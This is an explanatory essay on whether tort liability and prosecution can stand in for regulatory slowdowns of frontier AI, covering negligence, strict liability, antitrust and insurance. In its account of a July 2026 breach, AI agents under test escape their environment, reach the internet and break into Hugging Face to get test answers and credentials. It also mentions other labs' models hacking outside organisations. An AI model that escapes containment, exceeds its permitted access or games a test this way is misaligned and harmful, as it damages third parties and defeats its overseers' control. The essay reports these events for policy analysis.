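# Liability and prosecution as an alternative to slowing AI down, and their limits against rich developers

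## What is the choice between slowing AI down and punishing harm afterwards?

A government can set rules that a company must meet before it makes or sells a dangerous product, or it can let the company go ahead and hold it responsible for any harm that follows. American drug makers face both. They need a regulator's approval before they sell a new medicine, and patients can still sue them later. Most household goods go on sale without anyone's approval, and the prospect of a lawsuit or a fine is much of what keeps their makers careful.

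In 2026 this old question arose for the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The heads of several of these companies asked for a slowdown, meaning a rule or agreement that delays the training or release of AI systems before harm occurs. Critics on the left and the right responded by calling for after-the-fact enforcement, meaning lawsuits, civil penalties and prosecutions that begin after harm or a breach of law.

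People who write rules in advance have to guess which systems are dangerous, and will delay some harmless ones. A judge who hears a case afterwards knows what happened and who was hurt, but can't undo the harm. Liability and prosecution prevent harm only if developers expect them and act differently as a result.

### Who can bring a case, and what a court can order

Take a company that makes electric heaters. One of its heaters catches fire and burns the kitchen of the buyer's neighbour.

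The neighbour can sue the maker for a tort, a wrong for which the injured party can claim money or a court order. In a negligence claim, the neighbour must show that the maker failed to take reasonable care, for instance by skipping a safety test that other makers run. Under strict liability, the maker must pay even if it took reasonable care. Product liability, which holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products, uses both standards. A neighbour who can prove that the heater left the factory with a bad wire does not usually have to prove that the factory was careless.

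If the neighbour wins, the court awards compensatory damages to pay for the loss, in this case a new kitchen and the hospital bill. If the maker did something much worse than make a careless mistake, such as hiding reports of earlier fires, the court may add punitive damages to punish it and deter others. The neighbour can also ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, which here might require the maker to stop selling the heater.

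A state attorney general or a federal agency can sue over the same heater even if the government lost nothing in the fire. If the maker advertised the heater as safety-tested when nobody had tested it, the state can ask for an injunction and a civil penalty, which is money the maker pays for breaking a law and which doesn't require a criminal conviction. The penalty goes to the state and does not pay for the fire damage.

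In practice, public prosecutors bring criminal cases. For most crimes, they must prove that the accused intended the harm, knew of it or recklessly ignored the risk. They must also prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, whereas the neighbour only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal court can send a manager to prison, but it can punish the company mostly through fines and supervision.

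Two things can weaken liability. If the fire destroys the whole street and the heater maker's assets and insurance cover only a tenth of the loss, the maker is judgment-proof for the rest, meaning it cannot pay. The threat of having to pay that part therefore gave it no reason to be careful. Congress could also pass a heater law that overrides the state law under which the neighbour is suing. Lawyers call this preemption, and it can end a good claim before a jury hears it.

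Injunctions are the main reason that slowing AI down and punishing harm afterwards overlap. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, over the breach described next, seeks both civil penalties and an order to end what the state regards as a continuing danger to the public. A judge who ordered OpenAI to stop testing certain models until it had repaired its test environment would delay AI development, though only at one company and only after something had gone wrong.

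### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, using a test called ExploitGym, and had deliberately left off safeguards that it applies to its public products. According to OpenAI (2026), agents (AI systems that pursue long tasks with little supervision) running on these models escaped the closed test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a New York company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release.

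Published figures for the length of the attack run from two and a half days to more than four, mostly because people have timed different things. Fortune (2026) gives Hugging Face's dates of July 9 to July 13. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* cites Hugging Face's analysis for a total of more than four days, with about two and a half in the company's own systems. California's attorney general also gives roughly two and a half days for the attack on Hugging Face. The figures are consistent if the whole campaign lasted a little over four days and the agents entered Hugging Face around July 11. Some of the confusion in the press may come from a correction by Hugging Face. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that the company corrected the duration after publishing its detailed reconstruction on July 27.

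The agents took some 17,600 actions, but most failed, and the agents reached less than that number might suggest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its platform, and its published software was clean. It was still checking for effects on customers and partners when it published the disclosure, and the July reconstruction added findings about customer content. OpenAI confirmed that its models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database, and later found that they had also got into four accounts on four other services.

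Hugging Face's monitoring, which relies partly on AI, flagged the intrusion. The company shut the agents out, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and told the public on July 16, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI said on July 21 that the agents were its own.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out, which bears on how well it was watching its own tests. OpenAI's statement says its security team discovered the activity. The California Attorney General alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it, days later. Willison's timeline, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, partly supports both accounts. OpenAI's staff identified an attack on their own systems on July 19. The next day they asked Hugging Face to help cancel some Hugging Face credentials they had found, and learned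 that it had already done so. They realised only then that both companies were dealing with the same incident. On this timeline, OpenAI's staff did notice that something was wrong, but six days after the attack had ended.

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident, published 91 pages of their own the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited the groups' assignment to July 7 through 13. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped, but the assignment left out most of those weeks.

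Other companies then looked through their own records. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked into another company (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Associated Press).

People who studied the breach disagreed from the start about whether to describe it as the AI's act or OpenAI's. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, called the attack almost entirely self-directed. The social scientist Hannes Cools objected that people had chosen to switch the safeguards off, and that talk of a rogue AI drew some of the criticism away from the company. Both descriptions can be true, and both matter legally. A human decision to remove safeguards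 is the kind of fact that supports a negligence claim, but a crime is much harder to prove when no human ordered the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### The laboratories ask for a slower pace

Some of the pressure for a slowdown came from inside the industry. In the month of the breach, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. The obstacle was competition, which puts pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

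On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive came out in favor of slowing AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for this change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, which hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage but looked to Amodei like a preview. Within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents that behaved just as badly but were more capable might be able to take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The breach is thin evidence for that figure, but the forecast explains why Amodei wanted action before the next incident.

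In the essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have, so the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stated explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. He said he had thought little of calls for a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones, but he argued that an extra year or two would now be worthwhile.

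Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, backed the call the same day, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. Within three days, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, called the proposed coordination a cartel and asked why existing laws were not enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the laboratories really wanted an exemption from liability.

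On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He also announced steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. For its next model, it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that no security incident prompted the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, contrasts the 14-day wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

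The November essay also answers Bessent's charge, at least in words. Amodei writes that regulation should not weaken tort liability, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wants companies to pay when they fail to exercise reasonable care, a negligence standard that is milder than strict liability. He also rejects the idea that liability could ensure safety without regulation. Both sides say they want to keep after-the-fact enforcement, so Amodei and the critics disagree about whether it is enough.

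### Four things that people call a slowdown

Much of the argument goes astray because people use one word for four different arrangements.

A company can pause its own work, as Anthropic did in November. This takes no law and no one's permission, and the company can end the pause whenever it likes. Pausing can also lose the company ground to its competitors. Lotz quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week pause is a real concession. People who favour liability don't object to this kind of pause, and fear of a lawsuit is one of the few commercial reasons a company might choose it. They offer liability as an alternative to the other three arrangements, all of which need the government to permit or compel something.

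Coordinated pacing, in which rival companies agree to slow down, runs into US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors not to compete. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei acknowledged coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. By September 20, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI, basing their complaint on the executives' public statements.

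Under pre-release approval, a developer may not release a model until a regulator or licensed evaluator has cleared it. Requiring the developer to run tests does not amount to approval unless someone outside the company can block the release. An approval rule can also miss models that are never released. One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face breach was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it, though evaluators stationed inside the company during training might have.

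A legal moratorium forbids some kind of AI development, for everyone the law can reach, until a set date or until a condition is met. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, development would resume as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. The two also disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei speaks of a year or two, while Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead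 over China, and so sees no way to get that much time without a deal.

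## Why do some people prefer liability and prosecution to a slowdown?

Most people who prefer liability object to the government's role in a slowdown. They expect officials to handle it badly or AI companies to turn it to their advantage, so they would rather rely on the courts. They come from both parties and agree on little else.

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, answered Amodei's September essay within a day. In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI were free to slow down by themselves and shouldn't expect any favours for doing so, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He said that suspending antitrust law would let them form a cartel. He also told them to stop pretending that they needed "a regulatory approval process that supersedes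 product liability", as quoted by Josh Marshall in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*.

Sacks supports some rules. In a September 14 interview with Bloomberg, he called transparency and auditing standards a good idea, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. He also agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan had written the day before that AI companies could face civil and even criminal cases if they released unsafe technology.

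On the left, Wimbish and Dayen wrote a few days after a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, said that AI could kill us by the end of the decade. They think mass panic is the worst setting for making policy and see existing law as the calmer course. They also suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow down because they were burning through money. That explanation fits Anthropic poorly. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had reached annualised revenue of $65 billion by August and had positive adjusted operating income in its latest quarter.

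Marshall, who runs the liberal site Talking Points Memo and plainly dislikes Sacks, thought the proposed slowdown was a somewhat good development. But he agreed that liability was a key issue. He believes big technology companies have for 25 years left other people to bear costs that their products create.

### Companies capture the officials who regulate them

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the agency that is supposed to restrain it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) explains why this could easily happen with AI. A rule about AI matters a great deal to a few companies and only slightly to each member of the public, so the companies put far more effort into shaping it. Officials also know less about the technology than the companies do, and have to go to them for advice.

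Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, thinks this is already under way. He criticised people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI for funding outside groups that campaign for stronger regulation (Brock, 2026, *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*). He also warned of an oligopoly that would control policy together with the government. His small stake in Anthropic is weak evidence about his motives, since either strict or loose rules could make it more valuable.

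People on the left also worry about who would control an AI regulator. The economist Dean Baker, who has also called for prison terms, would prefer good regulation but distrusts the officials who would run it. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout points out that AI companies have asked for a new regulator that deals only with AI, for preemption of state laws and for immunity from antitrust law. She argues that companies find a new regime far easier to control than an old one. She wants many enforcers instead, including state attorneys general and private citizens who can sue, so that a company that captures the federal government would still face other enforcers.

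A good argument for private lawsuits is that a developer can neutralise a federal agency's work by winning over that one agency, but to neutralise tort law it has to persuade judges and juries in fifty states. But van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that frontier developers may be rich enough to influence the law in many courts at once, and that industry groups have long lobbied for "tort reform". Congress could also preempt tort law in all fifty states with a single statute.

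The capture argument is much weaker for prosecution. Prosecutors are officials too, and a company that could win over an AI agency might also win over the Justice Department. Teachout's answer is to spread the power among many enforcers, but that works better for civil suits than for federal crimes.

Amodei answers the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and spare their smaller competitors. Kahn reports that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt developers whose revenue or training spending is below a set level. These exemptions protect small companies from rules written for large ones, but they don't stop large companies from helping to write weak rules for themselves.

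### Rivals that slow down together form a cartel

When competitors agree to make less of something, customers usually pay more and have less to choose from. Sacks, Wimbish and Dayen object that AI companies jointly pacing development would be a cartel of this kind. Wimbish and Dayen add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seemed to be setting up a body to write their own standards. Teachout thinks collusion would also damage liability, because a cartel could gain enough political power to escape the usual pressure of lawsuits. She says companies can share safety information without colluding.

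In negligence cases, courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by comparing it with the rest of its industry. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If the leading developers agree on a weak standard, each can later point to it in court as normal practice.

Sacks's advice to slow down without an agreement does nothing about the competition that made the companies ask for one. Liability helps with part of this, because careless rivals also have to expect lawsuits, but it does little about rivals in countries where American judgments have no force. Weil (2024), one of the leading academic supporters of liability, concedes this limit in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* and accepts that there may be a case for antitrust exemptions to ease the race between developers,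 a position closer to Amodei's than to Sacks's.

### Approval queues help incumbents and China

In August 2026, a month before Amodei's essay, Sacks attacked what he called a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He wrote that models would have to wait for testing and approval, and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints. He expected Anthropic to benefit, because it could comply with strict rules more easily than start-ups or developers of open-source models.

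Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they have to follow food safety and labour rules, which large chains probably find easier than family businesses do. He made a similar point about cars, which most people are happy to see inspected. He also noted that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content.

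The restaurant comparison shows that a regulated industry can stay competitive, but a frontier developer might need a new approval for every major model, while a restaurant doesn't need a new inspection for every dish. A wait of a few months also matters more when, as Amodei says, rivals are only a few months apart. And China may still let companies release powerful models without delay, even though the rules Kahn mentions make them label AI images.

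Liability can favour large companies too. According to *The Risks of AI Specific Liability Regimes*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, big companies can afford the larger legal teams and insurance bills that such regimes bring, while start-ups, nonprofits and smaller firms generally can't. An approval rule can exempt small developers by name or by size, but the ordinary duty to take reasonable care applies to everybody, and one large judgment can put a start-up out of business even if it is too small to compete seriously with OpenAI.

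### Developers know more about their models than officials do

Dickinson borrows an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central authority can gather all the scattered and changing knowledge that good detailed rules require. With AI, officials have to guess where the technology is going and write rules on questions nobody has settled yet. Federal rules take so long to change that they may stay in force after they have stopped making sense.

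Weil uses this to argue for strict liability in particular. A regulator can order companies to follow safety practices that already work, but would struggle to make them look for better ones, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A developer that must pay for harm whether or not it was careful has a reason to keep looking. Negligence liability gives a weaker incentive, because a developer can usually defend itself by showing that it did what careful developers already do.

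Knowing more only helps if a company looks for dangers and acts on what it finds. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that negligence law can discourage both. A developer may avoid investigating or recording a danger because a record would help someone who later sued. The paper also describes a version of the winner's curse, the tendency of the most optimistic bidder to win an auction and overpay. The developers most eager to release models may be those that most overrate their own safety.

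The Hugging Face breach partly supports this. OpenAI knew more about its test environment than any official did, yet its staff noticed something was wrong only after the attack was over. An official enforcing rules might have done no better, but an outside evaluator working on site might have noticed sooner. Sacks accepts independent audits, so he has no obvious reason to oppose such an evaluator.

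### Courts can act without a new law

Tort, contract and criminal law don't mention AI. Dickinson argues that their generality is an advantage, because fraud is fraud whatever tool the fraudster uses, and judges can adapt old principles one case at a time. Conservative and free-market writers made much the same argument in the days before Amodei's essay, including Bolt (2026) in *Here’s What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like*. *An Old-School Solution to the New Problems of AI* (2026), published in the Manhattan Institute's magazine, City Journal, made the case for the traditional tort system.

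More than two years before the breach, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a company that asks its model to write a computer worm as a test. The worm escapes through a hole in the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought it plausible that existing negligence law would make the company pay. They were less sure about product liability, the tool Sacks names, because by 2024 the few American courts to consider the question had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. Constantin reports that a European Union statute treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026.

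State officials and citizens can take an AI developer to court under existing laws, without waiting for Congress. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that many of the claims resembled those that Meta had settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. Private plaintiffs brought five more complaints. Most of these cases concern familiar complaints against technology companies, so they are a weaker guide to how a court would treat an escaped agent.

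Two of the people in the 2026 dispute had argued in the Senate three years earlier about how quickly courts can help. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the exchange from May 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and OpenAI's Sam Altman testified before a Judiciary subcommittee. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said that companies usually captured the agencies that oversaw them, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He had in mind a federal law that would guarantee anyone harmed by AI the right to sue, alone or in a class action.

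Altman thought people could already sue under other laws. Marcus said the plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and would work too slowly. Hawley asked whether it would be slower than Congress, and Marcus replied that in some ways it would, because litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley answered that the threat alone was powerful, and asked how IBM would like to face a $100 billion lawsuit. Marcus didn't want to give up lawsuits, but said existing law left gaps. For example, it was unclear which law would apply if somebody used AI to produce billions of pieces of misinformation.

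Hawley's joke about Congress still holds. In August 2026, Kahn repeated the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn added that this had become less true in California, though it remained true of federal law. But the October cases don't prove Marcus wrong, because a suit that takes days to file can take years to win.

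Hawley now supports both liability and regulation. On September 17, 2026, he mocked AI executives for announcing that the end of the world was near and then wanting an antitrust exemption as a reward, and he said they should be liable for what their bots do. He has also backed a bipartisan framework for regulating AI, and Marcus considers him a firm champion of both.

### Harmless uses don't have to wait

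Courts, unlike approval rules, deal only with systems that somebody accuses of doing harm, so the rest can go ahead. But a company that fears lawsuits may delay its own products. Kessler (2026), in *The Real AI Fear*, a Wall Street Journal column, argues that liability does much more than regulation to make companies safe. Kessler's example is BMW and Mercedes, which received approval in Germany in 2024 for cars that drive themselves while the driver reads a book. In 2026 both paused the rollout, citing costs, and went back to systems that need the driver to stay ready. Kessler is convinced that they feared liability, because a court would probably blame a crash on the driver with the older system but on the maker with the newer one.

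If Kessler is right, liability held back a product that a regulator had already approved. This is evidence that liability is powerful, but it also makes it hard to argue that liability doesn't hold back harmless products. By waiting, the carmakers may have prevented some crashes, or they may have kept a useful car off the road without making anyone safer. Weil accepts that the threat of liability will sometimes slow developers down and thinks this is often desirable, whereas some people want liability because they think it won't slow AI down.

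### Is it too early for AI liability?

Some opponents of approval rules don't want more liability either. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, argued that people have not yet worked out what to expect of AI and its makers don't fully understand it, so a judge without technical training could accidentally steer the whole industry. He also worried about the more than 1,000 AI bills then before American lawmakers, most of them in the states. Small companies may lack the compliance teams that let large laboratories follow dozens of state laws. He wanted Congress to set a single national policy and preempt state laws that conflicted with it.

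One of his examples was a Rhode Island bill. It would have let people who had never used an AI system sue its developer whenever the system did something that would count as negligent or intentional if a human had done it. The developer could lose even if it had been very careful. The bill would also have presumed that the AI had whatever state of mind the claim required, unless the developer could show otherwise. This presumption would spare victims from having to prove what went on inside a model, but it goes well beyond applying existing law.

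Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that the federal moratorium on state AI rules that Frazier favoured would remove emerging forms of accountability and put nothing in their place. Weil seems right on this point. If judges know too little to decide AI cases, someone else has to decide who bears the loss when a chatbot or an agent hurts a person, and without a federal law the victim usually bears it. Frazier himself called the lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had grown attached to a Character.AI chatbot, unquestionably warranted. His complaint about inconsistent rulings is harder to dismiss. The Fulcrum, which favours regulation, also warns that courts acting without guidance from Congress could produce contradictory precedents.

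The hardest cases for the free-market side involve people who misuse a model. Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would make developers liable when someone's use of their AI system causes harm. The libertarian magazine Reason objects that people can use almost any product maliciously, and doubts that Hawley would want to treat gun makers the same way. According to Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II*, the United States had already removed or severely limited this kind of liability for providers of railroads, telecommunications, electricity and the internet, though they could still be sued on other grounds.

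Teachout draws the opposite lesson from the history of the internet. She thinks Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post, taught a generation of technology investors to expect immunity, and she doesn't want Congress to do the same for AI. So people who want AI developers to be liable can still disagree widely about what they should be liable for. Many would hold OpenAI responsible when its own agents break into another company, but they would disagree about whether it is responsible when a criminal uses ChatGPT to do the same.

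### Nobody has to agree first on how likely catastrophe is

Wimbish and Dayen report that Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could cause human extinction above 10 percent. According to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks told the network that the fear of AI was becoming a panic. To justify a moratorium, legislators have to choose between such views. Someone who sues over a break-in only has to prove the break-in, so both Hubinger and Sacks could support the verdict.

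This makes liability attractive, and probably explains much of its bipartisan support. But courts still have to assess the risk. To decide whether a developer took reasonable care, a jury has to consider how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was, and what it would have cost to prevent. Weil observes that every programme for reducing AI risk rests on some estimate of that risk, even if nobody states it. He thinks juries will at least have better evidence for their estimates than regulators do, because they will be judging a specific failure of a specific system.

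Waiting for that evidence is a problem for anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate. A court can stay neutral between optimists and pessimists while harms are small enough to repair. If the pessimists are right, the first case that could settle the argument may come only after a harm that can't be repaired.

### Should liability replace regulation or support it?

In mid-September, Sacks shared an interview in which Lonsdale called for liability and attacked regulation. Marcus agreed about liability but said that this was no argument against regulation. He pointed out that aviation has both and would not be safe without regulation at several levels. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added cars, drugs and financial services as examples. She wrote that in these industries the government sets standards, somebody verifies that companies meet them, investigators look into accidents,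 and companies are liable both for breaking the rules and for causing harm.

Those examples show that a country doesn't have to choose. Lawmakers can require approval without taking away the right to sue, which answers Sacks's complaint about an approval process that supersedes product liability. The examples don't show how much of the safety comes from lawsuits and how much from inspectors. Marcus also suspects that investors like Sacks may be motivated by protecting their holdings in AI companies.

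Legal scholars had begun making a more careful version of this argument in 2024. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort if they had to pick one, but the United States had hardly any regulation of frontier AI, and they thought tort law could partly fill the gap in the meantime. Once regulation was in place, the two could reinforce each other. Juries could use safety rules to judge what counts as reasonable care, and the prospect of damages would give companies another reason to obey rules whose breach an inspector might miss.

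They doubt that tort law could be the main safeguard against harm from AI. A person whose bank login is stolen may never find out that an AI system was involved, let alone whose. Election interference and other damage to society may leave no single victim with a loss that a court can measure. Most good claims are settled, so judges get few chances to develop the law. For the largest harms, a developer would be unable to pay the damages.

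Weil wants tort law to be the main policy, with other policies covering what it misses. He argues that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. Making them bear it addresses that problem directly, whereas a regulator has to guess which precautions are worth their cost and will make some rules too strict and others too lax. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that strict liability could discourage valuable work, because developers would pay for the harm they do to others without collecting all of the benefit their work creates. Weil would keep developers liable for the harm and reward the benefit separately, through grants, tax credits and prizes.

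The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both argue that legislatures should improve tort law, and Weil says he is not arguing for leaving the job to judges. He agrees that tort law deals poorly with election interference, harms that cross borders, and hackers who work for foreign governments. The papers differ most on whether a legislature could rewrite the rules on damages so that developers take the risk of catastrophe seriously. Weil thinks it could, chiefly by allowing large punitive awards when a smaller accident shows that a disaster was possible.

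Weil therefore proposes going well beyond existing law. He would also consider making developers buy liability insurance, with the required cover rising as their models become more dangerous. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself would not be allowed to deploy its system. Weil admits that this is a hybrid of liability and regulation. The refusal would come from an insurance company instead of a government agency, but it would still delay the model's release.

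## How would the threat of paying later change what a developer does now?

Weil's view that developers should bear the cost of the risks they create comes from economics. A company pays for its chips and electricity, so it tries not to waste them, but it doesn't pay for exposing strangers to a risk. Economists call costs that fall on outsiders externalities, and they expect companies to create too many of them. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil gave the example of OpenAI selling a product that harms somebody other than the buyer. The product's price doesn't reflect that risk. But if OpenAI expects a court to make it pay for the harm, it has to consider that cost when it decides how much to test and when to release.

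A government could instead tax the risk, as many tax pollution. Weil used to campaign for carbon taxes but prefers lawsuits for AI. A tax suits carbon dioxide because every tonne does the same damage and nobody could trace a particular flood to a particular car. Two AI models of the same size may carry very different risks, which nobody can measure well before release, so a tax on size would cost a careful developer as much as a careless one. Lawsuits are also more practical for AI than for carbon, because a victim can often identify the system that did the harm.

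### Six months of testing

Suppose a developer could release a new model today, with a 5 percent chance that it will do $10 billion of harm to other people. Another six months of testing would cost the developer $200 million and cut the chance to 1 percent.

The expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. It is $500 million if the company releases the model now and $100 million if it tests first. Testing therefore reduces the expected harm to other people by $400 million and costs $200 million.

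If delaying a model's release to test it costs a company $200 million but reduces the expected damages by $400 million, a company that is certain to pay for the harm in full will wait. A company that will never have to pay for the harm will release the model at once.

Liability has now delayed the model by six months, although no official ordered a slowdown. The company waited because waiting was cheaper, and a rival with a safer model might have had no reason to wait. Weil wants liability to cause such delays. In the AXRP interview, he said a laboratory unsure of its system should hold it back for six months, until researchers have better tools for understanding it.

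The threat of liability delays the release only if the company's executives believe these figures. If they think that testing would cut the chance of harm from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, they expect it to save only $80 million, so they release the model early, even if they are certain that a court would make them pay for any harm. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised this objection. Weil conceded that liability alone would restrain developers less if they dismiss the danger, and said that this was a reason to make them buy insurance. An insurer that expects to pay for the harm must make its own estimate of the risk, and will charge more if it is less optimistic than the developer.

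### How much care is reasonable?

In a negligence case, a court has to decide whether the developer should have done the testing. The American judge Learned Hand gave a famous answer in 1947, in United States v. Carroll Towing Co., a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). A defendant who fails to take the precaution is negligent if

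B < P × L

Economists usually apply the formula to how much a precaution reduces expected harm. Here B is $200 million and L is $10 billion. Testing lowers P by 4 percentage points, so it reduces P × L by $400 million, and the company is negligent if it skips the testing. If the same testing cost $500 million, skipping it wouldn't be negligent.

Negligence can give a company at least as strong an incentive to test as strict liability does. A company that does the required testing owes nothing even if the 1-in-100 accident happens, so testing can save it the full $500 million it would otherwise expect to pay. Under strict liability, it still expects to pay $100 million after testing.

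But to win a negligence claim, the victim must show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. In the example, testing would have prevented four out of five accidents, so the victim could show that it would probably have prevented this one. If testing cut the chance of an accident only from 5 percent to 3 percent, it would have prevented two out of five, and under the ordinary rule the victim would lose even if the company had been careless. Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many claims against AI developers, because nobody can trace how a model came to do what it did.

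Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who worked with van der Merwe on the 2024 paper, defends negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replying that American judges often relax the rule when carelessness is clear but its effects are hard to prove. Ramakrishnan would go further and let juries infer carelessness without more evidence when a model malfunctions badly, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. This would bring negligence closer to strict liability in the most shocking cases. It would help less when a model does what a criminal asks, because the model hasn't obviously malfunctioned.

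### Should the company release the model at all?

The usual economic argument for strict liability is that it gives people a reason to limit how much of a dangerous activity they do, as well as to do it carefully. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses the example of motorists. Under a negligence rule, motorists who drive carefully don't have to pay for accidents, so they have no financial reason to drive fewer miles. But even careful driving sometimes kills people, so they drive too much. Under strict liability, they would have to pay even if they had been careful, so they would also consider whether each trip was worth the risk.

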